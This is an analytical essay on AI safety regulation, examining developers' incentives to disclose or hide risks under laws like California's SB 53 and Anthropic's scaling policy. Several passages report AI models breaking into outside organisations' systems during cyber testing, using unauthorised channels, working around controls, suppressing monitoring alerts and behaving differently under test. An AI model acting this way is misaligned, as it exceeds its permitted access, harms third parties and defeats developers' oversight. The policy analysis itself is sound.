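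A developer can be wrong about its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's admission, in its August 2026 risk report, that the filters had been off for eleven months in exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic then downgraded its own February safety verdict. A regulator who had relied on that verdict could have set too lax a standard even though nobody had lied.

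### Incidents that fall outside the definition

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) at first called the most capable of them a "pre-release" model, but a week later it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. A law that applied only at release would never have covered this model.

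Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the intrusion. California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but it applies only if three conditions all hold:

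- The model used deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.
- The way it happened shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The second condition arguably holds, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and was not trying to provoke an attack on a real company. The facts public at the time did not settle whether the models had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena think the third condition is the hardest to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited.

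A month later, after a long investigation, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described models that had communicated through unauthorised channels and worked around technical controls. The company called the incident a "warning shot". These findings make it easier to argue that the definition applies. But a company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, and it may not have investigated enough by then to know whether one occurred. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is meant to produce this information, so the law should not require a company to have it before the duty to report applies.

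Even a mandatory report doesn't have to contain much more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would decide what companies must report by how much an event is likely to change people's understanding of the risks. This would include surprising behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as biology, and security failures. They add that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. This puts candid companies at a disadvantage even if nobody tightens a standard.

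### When the developer does not know either

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began its review on 23 July, checked 141,006 past test runs, and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, realised that this was wrong. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

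In June, Anthropic could honestly have told a regulator that it knew of no case in which its models had broken into anyone's systems. When it started looking, it identified all three intrusions within a day. Nobody had known about them, but the developer could find out far more easily than the regulator because it had the records.

Freedman and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public knows about the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is true of Anthropic's case but only partly true of OpenAI's, since Hugging Face had detected and announced the breach. Governments sometimes find such behaviour themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing.

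Knowledge can also stay in one part of a company. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw signs in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these signs were, and the company discovered the full extent of the activity only after an alert on 19 July. Economic models of regulation usually treat the firm as a single actor that knows its own type, but a regulator who questions a real company may get a sincere answer from someone who doesn't know what a colleague has seen.

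Developers do not know everything about their own systems. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' abilities. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and suggests that disclosure works when the obstacle is a trade secret, but not when a system can manipulate its own evaluation. This hypothesis rests on one analyst's ratings of a few cases. If it is right, a regulator with full access to such a system could be as unsure about it as the developer.

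#### What shared ignorance does to the theory

If neither side knows a fact, the developer can't hide it, so there is no ratchet effect. The standard can still be wrong, because the regulator has to compromise between cheap and expensive safeguards, as in the earlier examples. But a promise by the regulator to ignore what developers reveal would not help, because somebody has to do the research to learn the fact.

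When some developers know no more than the regulator about whether their models are dangerous, a developer who does know can also claim ignorance. Suppose that half of all new models are dangerous, and that a developer who knows its model is safe can prove it. If every developer knew whether its model was safe, the regulator could assume that any model without such proof was dangerous.

Now suppose that 40 out of 100 developers don't know whether their models are safe, and that 20 of those 40 have dangerous models. Of the other 60 developers, 30 know that their models are safe and prove it, while 30 know that their models are dangerous and say nothing. The regulator sees 70 developers without proof, of whom 50 (71%) have dangerous models. It can't tell the 30 who are hiding the danger from the 20 who haven't discovered it.

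Developers can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model is safe. This makes it easier for them to withhold what they know, because a developer that offers no proof may not have any.

### Choosing not to find out

A developer may prefer not to make a discovery that it expects to bring new duties. This is the ratchet effect at an earlier stage, and the developer resembles Puller's firm that stops looking for cheaper ways to comply.

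In a made-up example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability, and a test would settle the question. The results would also help improve the product, so the test is worth 3 to the developer after its costs. If the test finds the ability, the law requires safeguards that cost 50 and prevent any accident. Without safeguards, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does 2,000 of damage, and the developer has to pay a share $s$ of that.

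On average, testing costs the developer $0.2 \times 50 - 3 = 7$. Not testing costs it $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 2{,}000 \times s = 40s$, where $s$ is the share of the damage it would have to pay. The developer therefore tests only if $s$ is more than 17.5%, although testing prevents an average of 40 in damage for a cost of 7.

If the developer would pay only 10%, remaining ignorant costs it 4 and testing costs it 7, so it doesn't test. A fine of more than 3 for skipping the test would make testing cheaper. Arnold and Llerena similarly point out that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum requirements for one, the company has reason to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously. Under a rule that only requires a test, a company could still test less rigorously, because a regulator can check whether a test took place more easily than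 whether the testers tried hard to find a problem.

#### Knowing without writing it down

A company can also discover a danger and avoid recording it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report possible design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer may later use the message in court. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that this risk makes the companies that best understand AI failures the most reluctant to document them. McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal exposure. That could make products safer but leave regulators with few records of what went wrong.

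Casper and colleagues use this problem to criticise the idea that governments should wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating AI. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to produce or publish it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft worked to fix the behaviour but never published a report on the cause.

Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules about process, such as duties to assess risks, keep records and report incidents, and postponing limits on what companies may build until more is known. If outsiders can inspect the records, a company has a reason to do work that will look careful on paper. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that process rules impose some burden, but they consider it much lighter than the burden of direct limits on AI systems, especially since leading developers have already promised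 to do much of this work.

Critics might also object that the records could lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't be protected from information about the products it uses. This is a good argument for giving governments the information, but it doesn't remove the ratchet effect, because a company that expects its records to justify a stricter standard will want to put as little in them as it can. A duty to keep records therefore works best if it specifies what they must contain.

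#### Reasons to look and to tell

Developers have to know what a model can do in order to sell it, and the same skill may be both valuable and dangerous, so they can't avoid learning about some dangers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful abilities in that area. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were then both hoping to go public and had to reassure governments as well as investors. The announcement also gave investors evidence that OpenAI had built a very capable model, a benefit that a company doesn't get from admitting it left a filter off for eleven months.

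Concern for reputation can lead a company to disclose even embarrassing information. Executives across the AI industry demanded more details after the Hugging Face intrusion (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI eventually published a full technical report. That pressure began only after outsiders knew about the incident. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour, because the company revealed intrusions that even the victims it reached had missed. But OpenAI had just admitted to a more sophisticated attack, and Anthropic drew attention to the differences. A company that made the same discovery without a recent case to compare itself to would have had more to lose by announcing it.

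Liability for negligence gives developers another reason to test. A court can hold a company responsible for failing to take reasonable care, which may include failing to run a test that a careful developer would have run. Ignorance is then a poor defence, while a record of thorough testing may help the company. In the example, a higher chance of having to pay raises $s$ and makes testing more attractive.

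Bengio and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Negligence law is also likely to be weakest for new dangers, because a court will find it harder to say that a careful developer would have run a test that nobody in the industry had thought of.

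## When a developer's own safety commitments become legal duties

A regulator that doesn't know what safeguards cost, or how well they work, can let each developer write its own standard and then hold the developer to it. California did this in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. This approach uses the developer's knowledge but also gives the developer a reason to be careful about what it writes down.

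### A standard that the developer writes

SB 53 requires a safety framework from any company that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. In the framework, the company must explain how it assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies and how it uses national and international standards, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The company must review the framework at least once a year. The law lets the company choose the thresholds and safeguards.

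The company must then do what it has written, and it may not mislead the public about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, so a single fine would probably do less harm to the company than the publicity. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) that the law sets a low floor. A company can pick any plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

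New York's RAISE Act imposes the same core duty to publish a framework and follow it. The European code goes further. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, although they set the criteria themselves. They also accept that they must often match the state of the art, which depends on what other companies do.

| | What the developer must live up to | If the developer promises less | If a competitor does more |
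|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Its own framework | Its duty shrinks | Its duty stays the same |
| New York, RAISE Act | Its own framework | Its duty shrinks | Its duty stays the same |
| EU code | Its own framework and, often, the state of the art | Its duty shrinks only as far as the state of the art | Its duty may grow |

Lawmakers built all three sets of rules on safety frameworks that companies had adopted voluntarily. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In a little over two years, Anthropic's voluntary practice had become a legal duty for it and its largest competitors.

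So far, lawmakers have mostly turned developers' practice of having a safety plan into a legal duty, without specifying what the plan must contain. Holden Karnofsky helped invent these plans and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he judges that regulation has not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

### What a specific promise costs

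A made-up example shows how a law like SB 53 changes what a developer is willing to promise. Suppose a specific promise, such as monitoring every internal use of a model, is worth $100,000 to a developer because customers and staff trust it more. Breaking the promise would cost it $200,000 in embarrassment. Without a law, the developer makes the promise if it has less than a 50% chance of breaking it.

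Now add a fine of $1 million and a 20% chance that the state discovers and proves the breach. Breaking the promise costs $400,000 on average, so the developer makes only promises that it has less than a 25% chance of breaking. In general, it makes a promise if

$$q < \frac{b}{r + pF}$$

where $q$ is the chance of breaking the promise, $b$ is the benefit of making it, $r$ is the cost to the developer's reputation of breaking it, $p$ is the chance that the state proves the breach, and $F$ is the fine.

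The developer therefore drops a promise with a 40% chance of failure once the law applies. Ambitious promises are the most likely to be dropped, because nobody can be sure of keeping them. The developer can also make a promise vaguer instead of dropping it. A breach of a pledge of "appropriate monitoring" is hard to prove, which lowers $p$.

But the law can also make promises more informative. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of breaking the monitoring promise and a careless one has a 40% chance. Without the law, both make the promise, so the regulator can't use it to tell them apart. With the law, only the careful developer makes it, and the regulator gets this separation without paying anyone. The benefit is smaller if the careless developer can switch to vague wording that sounds just as good.

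This legal exposure is different from the ratchet effect, which arises only when a developer expects lawmakers to see what it does and require it later. A developer would face the same exposure even if California promised never to amend SB 53, because the duty comes from the developer's own commitments. The exposure gives a developer a reason to commit to less in writing while still doing the same safety work. Because lawmakers can learn from practice as well as from promises, the ratchet effect gives it a reason to do less of that work or to hide it.

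Karnofsky's account suggests that lawmakers could realistically turn developers' existing safety practices into legal duties. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about which practices are feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require what developers already do. He welcomes this and hopes that more and more measures will become law this way. A developer that dreaded this process would have a reason to hold back under the ratchet effect, because any safety measure it adopted could become mandatory.

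### Two documents at Anthropic

If the law punishes a company for missing the goals in one document, the company can put the goals it is less sure of meeting in another. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework since 2023, would continue as a voluntary statement of best practice, even where best practice went beyond the law or differed from it.

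This is what the example predicts, but a more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic wrote two documents because the law and its voluntary policy deal with different harms. SB 53 defines catastrophe by fixed numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, while Anthropic's policy uses the word for the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which the next version of the voluntary policy left out.

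Comparing the two documents promise by promise would help distinguish these explanations. If legal exposure shaped the documents, the compliance framework should contain fewer promises that an outsider could check, even about the biological and chemical risks that both cover. If the documents differ only in scope, their promises about those risks should be about equally specific.

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and its announcement praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Keeping two documents weakens that protection. California can hold Anthropic to the compliance framework, but the company's most ambitious goals are in the other document.

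### A dispute over one clause

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this level required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

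OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk accompanied long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had not shown that ability. But Nolan reports that OpenAI also acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

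A blog post from before the dispute gives the critics some support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on AI Lab Watch, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The post listed long-range autonomy separately, among the framework's "research categories". Someone with no stake in this model had apparently read the cyber level as the trigger, though that doesn't prove what OpenAI meant by the clause.

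No public finding or penalty had followed by early December 2026, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Developers therefore still don't know whether vague wording is a good defence. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If California treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would gain little by being vague. But if it gave them the benefit of the doubt, each would have a strong reason to make its next framework a little less clear.

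The dispute also shows that declaring a danger can create trouble for a developer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company treated the model as having reached the high level even though it had no definitive evidence that it had. This is the opposite of what the theory of hidden danger predicts. But if OpenAI had not declared the danger, the Midas Project would have had no disputed safeguard to point to. Another developer might conclude that it is safer for itself to wait for definitive evidence.

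#### A lawsuit that did not need SB 53

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to every business. It alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that the company broke its own internal policies.

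The court has not ruled, but if the argument succeeds, a safety promise can create liability wherever a company makes it. Voluntary policies and blog posts would then offer less protection than the design of SB 53 suggests.

The state also used the company's own disclosures against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its published research on how more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers might well respond by advising their clients to publish less.

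Withholding information also looks risky. In its complaint, the state treats this as a further offence, accusing OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had told the Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company responded to the lawsuit that every major developer has this problem, and that it has published detailed reports and will keep working with the state. The lesson for developers deciding what to disclose is mixed, because the state also used what OpenAI published as evidence.

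### The pause that Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026, about two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic withdrew a central promise from its voluntary policy.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group.

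The official reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky's second reason is more closely related to hidden information. The next thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made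 any unreasonable judgements. Williams and Freund also describe a perverse incentive not to declare that thresholds have been reached.

The earlier example of a developer deciding whether to test its model shows how strong this incentive can be. In that example, a dangerous result led to safeguards costing 50. If it led instead to a pause costing 500, testing would cost the developer $0.2 \times 500 - 3 = 97$ on average. Not testing would cost it at most 40, even if it had to pay for all the damage from an accident, so no amount of liability would persuade it to test.

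In that example the pause isn't worth its cost to society either, since a dangerous model causes 200 of damage on average. If an accident did ten times as much damage, the pause would be worthwhile, and the developer would test if it expected to pay more than about 24% of the damage. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's decision is about which case is more realistic. Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued. People who expect a far worse catastrophe, or who think a pause would alarm governments into acting, will value a pause more.

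Uncertain evidence makes the pressure harder to resist, because a company can lean towards calling a risk low or high without lying. Anthropic activated its current protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of a model helping with chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

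Karnofsky's testimony is somewhat less reliable because he led the change and this argument helps justify it. But he is also making an unflattering admission that commercial pressure affected his own company's risk assessments. Anthropic had written the rule itself and could rewrite it. A company facing a similar threshold in law would feel the same pressure but couldn't remove it by changing the rule.

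#### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's old policy always had an exception. Its second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company nevertheless broke promises that people had relied on. Anthropic employees had told outsiders that the policy would bind the company. The old exception also applied only when another developer went first, while the new policy allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first. Mowshowitz still thinks it was better to announce the change early than to break the commitment once it applied.

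The episode gives regulators reason to be cautious about treating voluntary promises as evidence of what is feasible. Anthropic promised safeguards that it later decided it could not deliver alone. A law that copied the 2023 policy word for word might have required something no company knew how to do in time.

### Four explanations for one retreat

Competition, infeasible safeguards, legal caution and the ratchet effect are four possible explanations for version 3.0. They differ in which promises a company would be expected to drop and in what would persuade it to make them again.

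| Explanation | Promises the company drops | What would bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Those that slow it down while competitors carry on | Competitors accepting the same limits |
| Infeasible safeguards | Those it doesn't know how to keep in time | A technical advance |
| Legal caution | Those a court could enforce | Legal protection for honest failures |
| Ratchet effect | Those that reveal it could meet a stricter rule | A believable promise not to tighten the rule |

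In Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. These conditions are consistent with competitive pressure, since they are the ones under which caution would least weaken Anthropic's position against its competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, keeps a section of commitments related to competitors.

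Infeasibility is another possible explanation, but it is hard to separate from competition because the company could have met some of the targets by pausing development for long enough. Pausing was so hard to accept because other developers would have continued. The two explanations predict different behavior if all the leading developers accepted a common limit. Anthropic should then be willing to restore its promise to pause if competition was the main obstacle, but it should still hesitate to promise the safeguards by any particular date if the safeguards themselves were the obstacle.

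Legal caution explains why Anthropic created a separate compliance framework better than it explains why Anthropic dropped the pause. The pause was in its voluntary document, where SB 53 posed less legal risk. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change for about a year, since well before California passed the law in September 2025. The policy's record of changes shows that Anthropic had been loosening it even earlier. In October 2024, it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive independently. Legal caution could still have played some part, since European officials and companies were already negotiating their code in early 2025.

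The ratchet effect is the weakest explanation of why Anthropic withdrew some of its safety promises. Under the ratchet effect, a company would hide safeguards that are cheap and work well, but those promises were expensive and uncertain. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Karnofsky wants practices like these to become law.

Anthropic also agreed to reveal more. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Karnofsky expected honesty to be easier in these reports because no particular conclusion would force the company to stop. The August 2026 report gives his view some support, since Anthropic used it to disclose both Model 2 and the lapse in its contractor filters. But Anthropic might have disclosed these under the old policy too,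 and it still decides most of what goes into the reports. It needs an outside review only if a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out a great deal.

The reports may also have shifted the pressure to Anthropic's assessment of how much danger its models add. The company can now justify going ahead by arguing that they add little to the danger competitors already create. Its board must approve a decision that depends heavily on this argument, but the company now has a reason to find that the added danger is small.

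Anthropic's promise to match competitors is the hardest commitment to explain by the ratchet effect. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it promises to make a significant effort to do at least as well. This is a voluntary version of Japan's Top Runner programme, and a company that mainly feared rising standards would be unlikely to volunteer for it. The promise is weak, because Anthropic judges the evidence itself and doesn't have to delay a model while it catches up. It also depends on knowing what the competitor's safeguard costs, which no law requires the competitor to disclose.

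A real ratchet effect would produce different evidence. Developers would announce cheap safeguards soon after a legislature had finished revising its rules, the way television makers released efficient models just after Japan set its standard. Inspectors or former employees would report that companies had built effective safeguards without using or disclosing them. Companies would also disclose less in Europe, where one developer's progress can raise the standard for all, than in California, where each developer is held mainly to its own plan.

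## Whether regulators can bind themselves, and rules that only tighten

A developer deciding whether to reveal a cheap safeguard has to guess how the regulator will use the information. The ratchet effect would disappear if the regulator could credibly promise to ignore the information, but the argument's second premise is that regulators can't make such a promise. In practice, statutes, review dates and courts bind regulators to some promises much more firmly than to others.

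### What can hold a regulator to its word

A statute can bind the agency that enforces it. If a law fixes a standard until 2029, the agency can't tighten it in 2027, whatever it has learned by then. But in Britain and the United States, a later statute overrides an earlier one, so a legislature can't guarantee that its successors will keep the standard fixed.

A government can, however, make a promise expensive to break. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded investors to take over failing savings banks by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages, though Congress remained free to change the rules. Under a similar contract with an AI developer, taxpayers would have to compensate the company whenever a newly discovered danger called for a stricter standard.

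Courts slow both the loosening and the tightening of rules. In 1983, the US Supreme Court decided that officials hadn't justified withdrawing a rule that required automatic seat belts or airbags in cars. An agency also needs good reasons to tighten a rule, but a cheap safeguard that works is a very good reason. Courts therefore give a developer that has just demonstrated such a safeguard little protection from a stricter rule.

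Fixed review dates limit when a regulator can revise a standard, but not by how much. Concern for its reputation could also restrain the regulator, as in Ekmekci and colleagues' model, but only while the regulator still has other companies to learn from.

A candid firm would want regulators to promise not to tighten a standard when someone invents a cheaper way to comply, but some laws forbid that promise. Heyes (1995), in *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, describes British and American laws that require agencies to weigh a standard's benefits against its costs. Under these laws, an agency has to tighten the standard when compliance becomes cheaper.

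### Why rules tighten more easily than they loosen

Crises are one cause of the one-way ratchet, because they create pressure to add rules, while a year without accidents creates no comparable pressure to remove them. Buie-Moltz recounts in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that members of Congress introduced two AI safety bills two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsors of one bill cited the incident, while the other bill built on a draft from June.

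Fear of blame also discourages officials from relaxing rules. An official who relaxes a rule shortly before an accident will probably be blamed, even if the rule would not have prevented it, while few people blame an official for keeping a useless rule. The organised defenders that Lee describes in *The Regulatory Ratchet* can include consultants and equipment suppliers, who earn money from a rule, and companies that have already paid to comply and don't want new competitors to be exempt.

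#### Water permits

American factories and sewage works need a permit to discharge waste into rivers, and each permit lasts at most five years. Under a 1972 law, the Environmental Protection Agency bases limits for each industry on the best technology that the industry can afford. In 1987 Congress added an "anti-backsliding" rule, which generally prevents a renewed permit from setting weaker limits than the previous permit did.

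Regulators can therefore tighten a limit at each renewal but usually can't loosen it. A plant manager who proves that a new treatment process works may face a tighter limit for as long as the plant operates. But the rule is based on the limits in the previous permit, not on the plant's performance, so a plant that discharges half of what its permit allows keeps its current limit unless the regulator writes the lower figure into the next permit.

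The rule has exceptions. A regulator can relax a limit if the plant has changed substantially, or if new information would have justified a weaker limit when the original was set. If a plant has installed the required equipment, run it properly and still missed the limit, the regulator can set the new limit at the level the plant achieved. This last exception protects a plant when the regulator has misjudged what is feasible, but it also gives the plant an incentive to miss the limit while appearing to try.

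Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, found that many American paper mills discharged less than their permits allowed, and that stronger enforcement led even these mills to cut their discharges further. This isn't how they would behave if they were hiding everything they could do. But mills need a safety margin because their discharges vary from day to day, so the finding doesn't show whether they would have done even better without the anti-backsliding rule.

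#### Nuclear reactors

The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed "regulatory ratcheting" for much of the rising cost of American nuclear power. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he reported that requirements added between the early and late 1970s meant a plant of a given output needed 41% more steel and 27% more concrete. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added many more requirements.

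Radiation limits also have a built-in ratchet. Operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and Heyes notes that international guidance defines what is reasonable by comparing costs with benefits. An operator that finds a cheap way to reduce doses has therefore shown that it should reduce them.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) gives regulation a smaller role. It found that the cost of the reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of the increase. Low productivity on building sites also contributed a great deal. Stricter rules aren't necessarily a distortion, since Three Mile Island revealed dangers that the old rules had missed.

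The Commission has also tried to restrain itself. Since the 1980s, its "backfit rule" has generally required it to show that a new demand on an existing reactor would improve safety substantially and be worth the cost. If a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the restriction doesn't apply and the Commission doesn't weigh costs. It used that exception after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when it ordered reactor operators to prepare for a long loss of power. The Commission has thus limited routine tightening while keeping the power to respond to a serious danger. In 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard, so even decades of tightening may not be permanent.

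### How permanence raises the cost of candour

The earlier example of a standard without payments shows how the two ratchets combine. A low-cost developer that reveals its costs faces a standard of 8 instead of 6 from next year onwards, which costs it 4 more each year. Suppose the developer gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before.

| What the regulator does after the developer reveals its low costs | Total cost to the developer |
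|---|---|
| Keeps a promise not to tighten | 0 |
| Tightens, with a 30% chance each following year of going back | 9.7 |
| Tightens for three years, after which the change expires | 9.8 |
| Tightens permanently | 36 |

If the tightening is permanent, the developer needs an immediate gain of at least 36 to make candour worthwhile. A regulator that can promise never to loosen a standard, but can't promise not to tighten it, therefore gives the developer the strongest possible reason not to be candid. American water law comes close to this combination. The nuclear backfit rule instead limits tightening and allows loosening.

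### AI rules that governments have loosened

AI regulation has both tightened and loosened. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models more advanced than any that then existed. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan told federal agencies to remove rules that obstructed AI. The states could still regulate AI, because the Senate had voted 99–1 against a proposal to stop them (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025, *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*).

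In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It did not propose dropping the safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its power to fine those developers took effect in August 2026.

American policy then tightened again. The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government oversee new models before release. The same month, his administration cited national security in barring Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its newest systems. In less than three years, federal policy had gone from compulsory reports to none, then to voluntary oversight and a restriction on one company.

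#### Does expected weakening help disclosure?

If developers expect the government to reverse a stricter rule, they lose less by revealing what they can do. In the table, a 30% yearly chance of reversal reduces that loss from 36 to 9.7.

But that calculation assumes that the reversal does not depend on what developers disclose. Governments often relax rules because companies complain about the cost, and a company asking for a postponement would weaken its case by disclosing that its safeguards add only 1% to computing costs. The prospect of a weaker rule gives developers a new reason to hide cheap safeguards, even if the regulator never tightens a rule.

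Weakening a rule can also remove the duty to report, as the revocation of Biden's order did, and it reduces the reward for preparing early. A company like DuPont, which invested heavily in replacements for CFCs, gains much less if the expected ban is never imposed.

Companies that expect a rule to be weakened will therefore probably disclose more if the weakening would come from a change of government they can't influence, and less if they can bring it about by pleading high costs. AI developers lobby actively, so reduced disclosure is a serious possibility. Companies kept publishing safety tests after January 2025, but several had started before Biden's order, so this is weak evidence about the effect of revoking it.

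### Regulating early or waiting

If mistakes in a rule are hard to correct, a regulator has a reason to wait. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that early rules for a new technology can lock in its first designs, discourage experiments and protect established companies. He adds that American agencies face so many procedural hurdles that they often avoid updating their rules. This "ossification" differs from a one-way ratchet because it preserves rules that are too weak as well as those that are too strict. Dickinson prefers to rely mainly on general laws about fraud, injury and contracts, which courts can apply to new cases.

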